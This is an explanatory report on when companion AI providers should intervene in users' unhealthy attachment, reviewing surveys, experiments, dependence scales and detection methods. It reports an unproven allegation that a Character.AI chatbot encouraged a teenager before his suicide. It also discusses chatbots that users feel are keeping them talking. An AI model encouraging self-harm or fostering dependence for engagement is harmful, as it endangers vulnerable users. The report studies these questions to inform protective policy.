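# When and How Companion AI Providers Should Intervene in Unhealthy User Attachment

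## Companion AI and the means a provider has to intervene

A companion AI is a chatbot built or used for a continuing social, romantic or emotionally supportive relationship. It runs on a large language model, the same kind of software that answers questions and writes computer code, but people return to it for the relationship. Some users think of it as a friend, others as a partner or the one listener they can confide in. Its provider is the company that runs it and can see and change how it behaves.

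Most attachment to a companion AI is harmless, but some people come to depend on one in ways that damage their sleep, judgement or relationships, and often only the provider is in a position to notice. Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for comfort and help managing feelings. It becomes emotional overreliance when it is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. Whether a provider should intervene at that point depends partly on ethics and partly on practical matters, such as what the company can see and what it could lose by acting.

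### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Dedicated companion apps give the chatbot a name, a personality and a memory of earlier conversations. Many let the user pick a voice and decide whether the chatbot may flirt. Most are free at first, then charge a subscription for extras such as voice calls and image generation, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). Two of the best known are Replika, where a user builds up a single companion over time, and Character.AI, which offers many characters. Character.AI's users can browse characters that other users have written, including romantic partners, fictional figures, mentors and therapists, or write their own by specifying a name, a personality and some rules of behaviour (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025). The app had 21 million user accounts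 when it went to a bankruptcy auction in December 2026, though that figure may include inactive accounts (The News International, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business …*, 2026).

OpenAI designed ChatGPT as a general assistant, but people also use it as a companion. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey of which chatbots Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes had used in the past six months. ChatGPT came first at 83%, while Character.AI had 8%. Some of these people surely use ChatGPT for other things and confide in a different chatbot, but the gap is wide enough that a policy covering only dedicated companion apps would probably miss most companion use.

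Users' stated reasons for using a chatbot are also an unreliable guide to whether they treat it as a companion. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults on Character.AI, and only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it. When the same people described their chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner", including many who had come for entertainment.

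### How many people use chatbots this way

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship vary widely, mostly because surveys ask different questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among adults under 30, and 4% used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). The best recent figures for teenagers come from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice.

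The Elon survey reported a much larger figure, 27% of adult internet users, but its definition was loose. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months "to amuse or entertain themselves", as well as people who sought company when lonely (20% of the group) or romantic chat (9%). Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), based on a May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, found that 35% had tried a companion app, but 10% had done so just once and only 8% called themselves frequent users.

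These results can be reconciled. In the Elon group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, or about 8% of adult internet users. When Pew asked about companionship by name, the figure was 4%, and Verasight's figure for frequent users is 8%. Roughly 4% to 8% of American adults therefore seem to have a continuing relationship of some kind with a chatbot, and a larger group occasionally asks one for comfort. Even 4% is millions of people. None of the three surveys measured how many of them are worse off for it.

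### What a provider can and cannot see

The provider has the text of the conversations and usually the time of every message, so it can work out how often someone talks to the companion, for how long, at what hours, and whether the pattern is changing. It also has payment records and the age the user gave at registration. These records can be kept even when the app is sold. According to Character.ai's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users' chat histories will pass to the buyer with the app.

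Outside researchers rarely get access to companion chat histories, but *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,001 messages, from both users and chatbots, that 130 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had agreed to share. The mean history was 439 messages long and the median was 47, so a small number of users accounted for most of the messages. Among the 63 participants whose files had usable timestamps, the median number of separate sessions was two. A provider's own records are presumably fuller than these exports, but for many users even those may show very little pattern.

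A provider also cannot see what happens away from the app. It can see that someone writes at three in the morning but not whether that person works nights. It does not know if the user has friends, a job or a therapist, or whether evenings with the companion have replaced anything. Zhang and colleagues had chat logs but still needed a survey to find out how many people each participant was close to. This number mattered because people with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot.

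The text can mislead as well. Many users write fiction with their companions, and a line of despair may belong to a character. Nguyen and colleagues sorted their initial 155 transcripts by hand and set aside 41 as pure role-play. A stated age may be false. A provider may also see only part of a person's AI use, because 47% of the companion users in the Elon survey regularly used two or more chatbots.

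In the Elon survey, 39% of respondents had told an AI things they would not tell other people. One respondent valued it as a place to "vent my suicidal feelings without fear of judgment or action". Such a disclosure might justify intervention, but the remark suggests that this person discloses these feelings because nobody intervenes.

A provider that wants to act therefore has to work from signals, meaning anything in a user's messages or pattern of use that raises the probability of overreliance. Three terms help describe how well such detection can work. The base rate is the share of all users or messages in which the condition being looked for is present. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that are flagged.

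Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 messages show some behaviour associated with overreliance. This base rate of 10% is close to the 9.8% of user messages that Nguyen and colleagues counted in conversations that were not role-play. If a detector flags 125 messages and is right about 80 of them, its precision is 64% and its recall is 80%. Suppose the same detector is then used to find a behaviour present in only one message in 1,000, and it still catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary messages. In 100,000 messages, it finds 80 of the 100 real cases and raises 4,995 false alarms. Its precision falls below 2% because the behaviour is rarer, not because the detector is worse.

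### What a provider can do

Once a provider suspects that something is wrong, it has six broad means of responding. They run roughly from the least to the most disruptive for the user:

1. It can change how the model replies, for everyone or only for the user in question.
2. It can show a notice, such as a reminder that the companion is software or the number of a crisis line.
3. It can limit use, by capping hours or withdrawing features, as Character.AI did for users under 18.
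4. It can have a member of staff read the conversation.
5. It can contact the user directly, or contact someone else, such as a relative or the emergency services.
6. It can close the service, to one person or to all. In October 2026 Character.AI warned its users, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer came forward.

The ordering is approximate. Changing the model's replies doesn't restrict the user's access, but the provider can do it without telling anyone, and a user who feels close to a particular personality may mind it more than a pop-up or a time limit. A staff member who reads a conversation doesn't change what the user sees, but learns things the user may have told no other person.

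Friends, relatives and doctors can also ask how a user is or call for help, but they cannot change what the companion says next, and they often do not know it exists. This is the practical argument for expecting providers to act.

### The conflict of interest

The provider that would have to judge a user's attachment also earns its money from it. Character.AI's bankruptcy made one provider's finances public in unusual detail, through a court declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams. Subscriptions brought in at most $2.8 million a month, and revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Koebler (2026) reported on the filing for the news site 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays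 the figures.

Attachment increases revenue from each of a provider's usual sources. Users keep paying for a subscription until they cancel, advertising revenue grows with the time they spend in the app, and they make in-app purchases when they want more from the companion than the free version offers. If an intervention works, and a dependent user goes back to seeing friends and sleeping at night, the provider can lose revenue from all three. Providers therefore have a financial reason to set a high threshold for what counts as too much attachment.

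The cost of running conversations gives providers a reason to limit use, which discussions of "engagement" tend to leave out. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points to computing costs that rise with every exchange. By Adams's figures, Character.AI spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, nearly double its revenue in its best month. A subscriber on a flat fee who talks through the night may well cost more than they pay. For a provider that lives on subscriptions, the ideal customer never cancels but talks little, and the provider could afford to curb the heaviest use if that did not drive people away. Advertising weakens this restraint because each extra hour then brings in some revenue.

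A provider may intervene too little to protect its revenue, but fear of lawsuits can also make it intervene too much. Adams blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A provider in that position may find it safest to cut off anyone who looks like a risk, including people whose attachment was doing them good.

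It is hard to say how far these incentives shape what companions do. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users felt that their chatbot sometimes wanted to keep them talking. A chatbot that ends every reply with a friendly question could give that impression even if nobody designed it to hold users' attention. Providers hold the records that would show whether they tune their models for attachment, while researchers like Zhang and Nguyen depend on the data users choose to donate.

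### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A single lawsuit brought the question to public attention. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

Garcia alleged that her son had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from his life offline. She also alleged that the chatbot, which imitated Daenerys Targaryen from "Game of Thrones", encouraged him shortly before he died, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026). If her account is right, the company had evidence of trouble in the messages on its servers, which a parent would not normally see, but it could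 not see his withdrawal at home.

No judge or jury decided whether any of this was true. A court filing of January 7, 2026 announced that the parties had agreed to settle, and Reuters could not obtain the terms. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants settled four other cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The Psychiatric Times article, published two months after the settlement, presents the chatbot's encouragement as an established fact, though it remains an allegation.

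## When attachment to an AI becomes unhealthy

In her complaint, Garcia connects her son's death with his attachment to a chatbot. Few attachments end so badly, so providers need a way to tell which ones are concerning. Nguyen and colleagues separate how a person relies on an AI from how that reliance affects them. They treat neither affection nor heavy use as a problem in itself.

### Five things that are easily confused

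- Attachment is an emotional bond. An attached user feels affection for the companion, may think of it as a friend and would miss it.
- Frequent use is a matter of hours and messages. A person can chat for hours out of boredom or curiosity and feel no bond at all.
- Emotional reliance is looking to the AI for comfort.
- Emotional overreliance is the compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-damaging form of that reliance.
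- Relational harm is an adverse outcome that arises within or through the relationship with the AI, such as distress at something the chatbot wrote.

Any of these can occur without most of the others. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' sample had only a brief chat with a would-be AI friend, which went badly because their humour didn't match. The annotators recorded a relational harm, but it was not overreliance. They did not count distress that a user simply told the AI about, such as distress over a family quarrel, as a relational harm unless the exchange had caused it or made it worse.

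Of the 114 transcripts that were not pure role-play, 72 contained at least one behaviour associated with overreliance and 12 contained evidence of relational harm. Neither figure shows how many people were in trouble, because both categories are broad. Two of the overreliance behaviours, sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, made up 62% of all instances, and the researchers consider neither harmful on its own. The largest entry in the harm category is "negative emotions", which can mean frustration or boredom. That category also includes "dependency", so some of the overlap the researchers found between overreliance and harm comes from how they defined the two categories.

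### Why the threshold is not a matter of amount

In research on people who use AI to make decisions, overreliance is fairly clearly defined as accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. That test doesn't work for emotional support, because a comforting reply isn't right or wrong in the way a diagnosis is. A threshold based on how much support someone seeks from an AI would also be hard to justify, since an hour a day may be a lot for a parent of small children and very little for someone who lives alone.

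Nguyen and colleagues consider attachment unhealthy if the person's reliance on the companion is compulsive, is exclusive, or reduces their autonomy. Reliance is compulsive if the person keeps going back despite trying to stop or knowing that it harms them. It is exclusive if the companion replaces other people as a source of support. It reduces autonomy if the person hands the companion judgements that are properly their own, such as whether to end a marriage.

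This distinction is less clear than it looks. The same paper's introduction also lists "increasingly intense" reliance, and compulsion and exclusivity come in degrees, just as hours do. Someone still has to decide how many failed attempts to stop make a habit compulsive. But that decision is at least about whether the user is in control, which the number of hours doesn't measure.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses a related test, describing attachment to ChatGPT as concerning when it is exclusive and harms the user's well-being or relationships with people, or keeps them from meeting obligations. This definition may not be fully independent of the one from Nguyen and colleagues, since Munmun De Choudhury, who co-supervised their work, sits on OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.

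Nguyen and colleagues' definition of overreliance and OpenAI's test differ on whether attachment must harm the user before it counts as unhealthy. Suppose a woman has plenty of friends but lets her AI companion decide every quarrel with her husband. She is overreliant by Nguyen and colleagues' definition because she has given up some autonomy. She doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria for unhealthy attachment, because she isn't exclusively attached to the companion and it may not have harmed her yet. A provider that waits for harm will disturb fewer contented users, but it will act later and often miss harm that occurs outside the app.

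OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". That phrase describes how strong the attachment is, so the estimate doesn't establish how many of those users were harmed by it in any of the ways listed in the test.

### What dependence scales measure

Researchers also measure dependence with questionnaires. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with twelve statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six statements measure instrumental dependency, or relying on a language model for tasks and decisions, and six measure relational dependency, or treating it as a companion. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) tested a translation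 on 387 regular users and, after dropping one item, found that answers fell into these two groups.

The relational items on the Large Language Models Dependency Scale cover much that is harmless. One reads "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion", and another reads "It adds to my social life, making socializing more engaging and interesting", so a user whose social life has improved would score as more dependent. Only one relational item, about feeling less need to talk to others, comes close to measuring exclusivity. No item in either half of the scale mentions failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep or neglected duties. Researchers who use the scale disagree about what a high score means. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues describe it as a measure of problematic trust and dependency, while *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*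 (2026) holds that dependency on a language model does not in itself imply dysfunction. The items fit the second interpretation better.

A newer scale makes no claim to detect a problem. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people who had formed emotional ties to an AI, turned their descriptions into survey items and tested these on 673 Chinese users, most of them in their early twenties. The resulting Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory, or HAABI, has 20 items in four groups:

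- emotional realism, the belief that the connection is genuine;
- separation anxiety;
- emotional investment, chiefly confiding and sharing;
- romantic intimacy.

Users who saw their AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for those who saw it as a friend, partner or family member.

HAABI attachment scores correlated only weakly with daily time spent (0.27) and more strongly with the share of conversation that was emotional (0.44). Time alone is therefore a poor guide to attachment, let alone overreliance. The scores also rose with a measure of flourishing (0.53), but Chen and colleagues had reworded that measure to ask how people felt after talking to their AI. Someone fond of a chatbot is likely to agree that talking to it makes them more optimistic, so the correlation is better evidence that attached users value the relationship than that their lives are going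 well.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

Addiction researchers look for salience (an activity dominates a person's thinking), tolerance (it takes more and more to get the same effect) and withdrawal (stopping feels bad). *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists all three among the possible effects of a companion on its user. Some people do describe losing control. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Shen and colleagues that distinguishes three types of chatbot addiction, including escapist role-play.

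"Addiction" is a poor general description of attached users, though. Withdrawal doesn't distinguish addiction from attachment, because people also feel bad when a friend moves away. There is little evidence so far that users develop tolerance. In a large experiment described below, people grew most attached to a moderately warm chatbot and reacted against the warmest one, whereas in most addictions a larger dose deepens the dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which researchers assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

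The word "addiction" also implies that the cure is abstinence, which would be a strange aim for someone whose companion comforts them and doesn't harm the rest of their life. The term is best kept for people who have tried to stop and can't. "Overreliance" includes them, as well as users who rely on their companion exclusively or whose judgement has suffered, whether or not they have tried to stop.

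### What a month of daily use does

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the best-known experiment on the effects of chatbot use, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

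The randomised differences were small, and the conversations most like companionship did not produce the most dependence. After adjusting for time spent, people who used the engaging voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed (a regression coefficient of −0.11 on a five-point scale) and slightly less lonely (−0.03 on a four-point scale). People given personal topics became a little lonelier than those with a free choice, but also less dependent.

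The result that drew most attention was that people who spent more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), more dependent (0.10) and with more problematic use (0.04), and they socialised less (−0.05), even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have talked more because they were having a bad month, and OpenAI itself describes these links as correlations, not causal effects. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest users spent under 28, less than someone who talks to a companion for half an hour every night.

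Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell very slightly across the whole group. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. A person's loneliness at the start was by far the best predictor of their loneliness at the end, which suggests that most of it predated the experiment.

### Warm chatbots, liking and wanting

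In a larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the behaviour that distinguishes companions from other chatbots. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. To do this, they identified a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes humour, professed feelings, personal disclosures and shows of interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this direction in different amounts, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

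They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions for four weeks. Each weekday, participants talked with it for five to ten minutes about either emotional matters or government policy. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Yet people showed more attachment to the warm versions. Averaged over the month, their sadness when a conversation ended was 6 points higher than with the cold versions, and at the end they were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Users of every version felt less and less understood over the month. Kirk and colleagues interpret this pattern as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which researchers also see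 in addiction, where people keep craving what they no longer enjoy.

The researchers classed 23% of participants as individually showing this pattern, in which wanting rose while liking fell. That figure needs careful reading because it includes people who talked to cold versions, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Comparing the groups gives a better measure of the effect of warmth. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one for every 11. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and by the researchers' measure the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level.

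Mood improved a little after talking to a warm version of the AI, but this effect shrank over the weeks. After a month, Kirk and colleagues found no difference between warm and cold versions in users' emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and connection to others). People who discussed emotional topics had marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They seem to have missed a benefit rather than been harmed, since they did no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once, though the researchers had not randomised that comparison.

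The trial provides little evidence about heavy users, because everyone had the same short sessions. It found no sign that a warm chatbot made people lonelier, and if such an effect happened quickly, it should have shown up over a month with 2,028 participants.

### How companionship develops, and whether loneliness comes first

Users seem to carry some of their attachment from one chatbot to another. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then invited them to talk once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot with no companion features; 110 took part. Participants at first saw the chatbot quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week their impressions of the two had begun to converge. How they viewed their own companion strongly predicted how they came to view the new one. The study had no group of people without companions, so it cannot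 show how companionship affects loneliness, and with only one session a week, it did not test heavy use. The results do suggest that people used to relating to chatbots can form a similar tie to a plain one fairly quickly.

The longest follow-up so far, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so and later used them more for companionship. Of the 439, 108 had left Character.AI, and less intensive users were more likely to leave.

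After accounting for earlier well-being, Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between heavy use at the start and well-being a year later. Sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being, mainly through time spent with other people. Users who were more engaged at follow-up saw others less in person (coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17), and people who saw others less were less happy. These indirect effects were tiny, at about −0.02. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for displacement, the idea that time with an AI replaces time with people.

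The data fit equally well with people losing touch with friends first and then turning to the chatbot, because the study measured in-person contact only at follow-up, at the same time as engagement and well-being. The same team's earlier survey suggests this order, since people with smaller social networks were more likely to come for companionship. Nobody has yet shown which comes first, and for many people each probably reinforces the other. Heavy use is therefore a reason for a provider to look more closely at how someone is doing, but it doesn't show that the companion has harmed them.

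### The evidence of benefit

The evidence that AI companions help people has similar weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues cite five studies suggesting that companions can reduce loneliness, provide support or help people feel heard. Much of what users report is immediate relief, which Kirk and colleagues' trial found can fade quickly. But that trial recruited a cross-section of the public, most of whom presumably had other people to talk to. An average effect of zero could easily hide a real gain for the minority who had nobody.

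Individual accounts show how companions can help people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers or to concern them. The posts describe companions as a source of comfort, a place to explore one's identity and a way to rehearse difficult conversations with people. In the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues studied, one woman told her companion that it had helped keep her alive. Another woman's chatbot encouraged her to confide in others, and she said this had helped her grow.

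Both women were among the 12 participants whose transcripts also contained relational harm. The woman who credited her companion with saving her felt guilty about not spending more time with it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that some users are "satisfied dependents", who report both less loneliness and more problematic use. An intervention that ended their dependence might bring the loneliness back, so a provider would have to consider how the companion helps a user as well as how it harms them.

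### Four invented users

Four invented cases show how the definitions work in practice, and where they give out.

A student talks to her companion until four in the morning because it calms her. She sleeps through her classes, and every week she resolves to stop at midnight but fails. This is overreliance, and her repeated failure to stop makes it compulsive. If the attachment has also become exclusive, it meets OpenAI's test, because her sleep and coursework are suffering. These are relational harms because they result from the conversations. If insomnia kept her awake anyway and she only used the companion to pass the time, her use would be neither compulsive nor the cause of the harm. Namvarpour and colleagues found this harmful pattern in teenagers' own accounts, which mention disruption to school and social life.

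A writer spends six hours a day in role-play, building a long tragedy with an AI that plays most of the cast. His messages are full of grief and devotion, but these are his characters' feelings. He doesn't turn to the AI for comfort, so he isn't emotionally reliant on it, let alone overreliant. If he began to miss deadlines and couldn't stop role-playing, his use would be compulsive, but he still wouldn't be emotionally reliant unless he had come to need the characters for comfort.

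A housebound woman with no visitors and no family nearby talks to her companion throughout the day. She would score high on relational dependency and probably on the HAABI. Her reliance looks exclusive only because she has nobody for the companion to replace. Exclusivity has to mean that the companion displaces other people or that the user turns them away. Otherwise the definition would count isolation as a fault in the isolated person. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this risk for people who have few other places to find support. On these facts she isn't overreliant. She isn't by OpenAI's test either, because her attachment comes at nobody's expense. A change to the companion could still take away most of her company at once. She would be overreliant if a neighbour offered to visit and she refused because she preferred the companion.

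A widower talks to his companion every night about his day and his late wife. Over the past year he has seen less of his friends. The nightly talks are emotional reliance and are not in themselves a concern. Whether they have become overreliance depends on why he sees his friends less. He may be turning down invitations so as not to miss the conversation, in which case the companion is replacing people and both definitions probably apply. Or his friends may have been his wife's friends, fallen ill, or stopped calling because his grief made them uncomfortable, in which case the companion is filling a gap it didn't create. It would help to know whether he began seeing his friends less before the talks started, whether he can skip a night without distress, and whether he still accepts dinner invitations. A provider could learn some of this by asking him, but his messages alone might look much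 the same in either case.

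## Signs of dependence and how reliably they can be detected

Providers can look for signs of dependence in what users write to the companion, how they use the service, and how they answer questions about it. Each source can miss some signs. For example, a user may never tell the companion that they have tried to give it up, but the provider can ask about this in a questionnaire.

### What users write

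People write openly about losing control, though often not to the companion. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examined teenagers' posts about their overreliance on Character.AI. The most common theme was a conflict between wanting to continue and feeling bad about it. In 60 posts (18.9%), teenagers were frustrated with their own use, often because they couldn't stop. In another 30 they described obsessive use, and in 18 they expressed shame, which led many of them to hide the habit.

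Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found one message about compulsive return among the 12,726 that adults had sent to their companions. The two groups aren't comparable, since the teenagers were posting about overreliance in the first place. Still, people may well prefer to complain about a habit to others who share it. *Frictionless Love* (2026) uses a language model to label six signs of addiction, including relapse, in users' posts about their companions. A provider that reads only its own chat logs would miss these posts.

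### How they use the service

Some measures of chatbot use indicate dependence better than others. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, of whom 74 agreed that they felt dependent on AI. Participants reported how long ago they had started, how often they used chatbots, how long a session lasted and whether their use had changed. Only frequency and change over time clearly separated those who felt dependent from the rest. They typically used chatbots several times a day and said their use had increased a lot, while the others typically used them several times a week and said their use had increased a little.

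Session length did not distinguish dependent participants from the others, although some US states base their warnings on it. This is possibly because a long session can be an evening's entertainment, while many short visits suggest that a person turns to the chatbot whenever something comes up. But the study covered general chatbots, and only five of the 74 dependent participants used them for companionship. Many of the others described dependence as no longer being able to do coursework or make decisions without AI. The study therefore can't establish whether frequency is as good a sign of dependence on companion chatbots, though it may be.

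Why people use AI may matter more than how often they use it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after they had stated their motives for using AI. Those with stronger motives of any kind, from escape to getting things done, later reported more problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency accounted for 22%. For escape motives, the figures were 52% and 17%. A provider could infer both purpose and frequency from its logs.

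There are two reasons for caution. First, Suh and colleagues measured purpose and problematic use in the same survey, and one item on the problematic-use scale asks whether people turn to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Anyone who uses AI to manage their feelings will tend to score higher on both. Second, only seven participants scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale, so the study mostly compares people who have no problem with people who have a slight one.

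Providers can measure change over time more easily than users can remember it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. For most, the share of conversations with emotional content stayed level or fell, but for a small group it rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives caused the rise. A provider would have the same difficulty, so a rising trend is a reason to ask how someone is doing.

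### What they report when asked

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask directly about things that chat logs rarely show. Fang and colleagues gave their participants a problematic-use scale with items on failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, and hiding use from family, friends or therapists. Hwang and colleagues asked companion users whether they felt an urge to use the companion more and more, and whether they would get restless without it. These items measure something much closer to compulsion than the questions about friendship and comfort on the dependence scales do.

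A questionnaire can miss people who consider themselves dependent. In Milton and colleagues' survey, the 74 participants who considered themselves dependent disagreed on average with the items on existing dependence scales, and their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was "strongly disagree". Milton and colleagues conclude that researchers should rethink the scales. But the emotional items may have worked correctly, since most of these people depended on AI for tasks rather than comfort.

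Users may also answer dishonestly. Someone who hides their use from their family may not admit it to the company that sells the service, and the most attached users may fear losing the companion if they answer truthfully.

### Fourteen behaviours in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of what overreliance looks like in companion chats. They compiled a list of 14 behaviours from 44 earlier papers and, after excluding pure role-play, looked for them in 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five annotators read each transcript in order, labelled every user message independently and then reviewed one another's labels. A label counted only if a majority supported it.

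The table gives the number of messages and transcripts in which each behaviour appeared. The agreement column shows how much annotators agreed before they conferred, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The last column gives the highest score any automated detector achieved, out of 1.

| Behaviour | Messages | Transcripts | Agreement | Best detector |
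|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of one's private life | 608 | 35 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Deferring to its judgement on emotional matters | 87 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distress when it steps out of its role | 42 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
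| Taking on its apparent emotions | 32 | 9 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Fear of losing it or of its changing | 27 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Hurt after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Claiming that it is uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Feeling less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| No longer needing to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0.66 | 0 |
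| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |

At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%) but in only 9.8% of user messages. Observable relational harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). A provider that treated any single behaviour as a warning would therefore flag most of these users, and most of the flagged transcripts would contain no observable harm.

The behaviours were also unevenly spread. Five transcripts contained 60.7% of all labelled messages, while the median transcript among the 72 had four such messages. This makes some of the rarer behaviours hard to generalise about. For instance, all 27 messages expressing fear of losing the companion came from two transcripts.

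Trained readers agreed fairly well overall, with a median agreement of 0.73 across the 14 behaviours. Agreement was lowest for compulsive return, at 0.53. If readers who can see the whole conversation often disagree about whether someone is returning compulsively, developers don't have a clear target for a detector.

### How well software finds them

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could reproduce the annotators' labels. They used three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, which they could run themselves without sending intimate conversations to another company. For each behaviour, a model read one message with up to five messages on either side and answered yes or no. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. They considered a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 for yes answers and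 averaged at least 0.80 across yes and no answers.

By this standard, 12 of the 14 behaviours had at least one satisfactory detector, which is encouraging for models that had no special training for the task. But the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of model and prompt per behaviour and reported the best, and a provider couldn't count on choosing the best one in advance. The choice mattered a great deal for some behaviours. In some tests, GLM found every instance of users feeling less alone, while Kimi found none in any test. The models also saw what came after each message, which a detector couldn't do during a live conversation.

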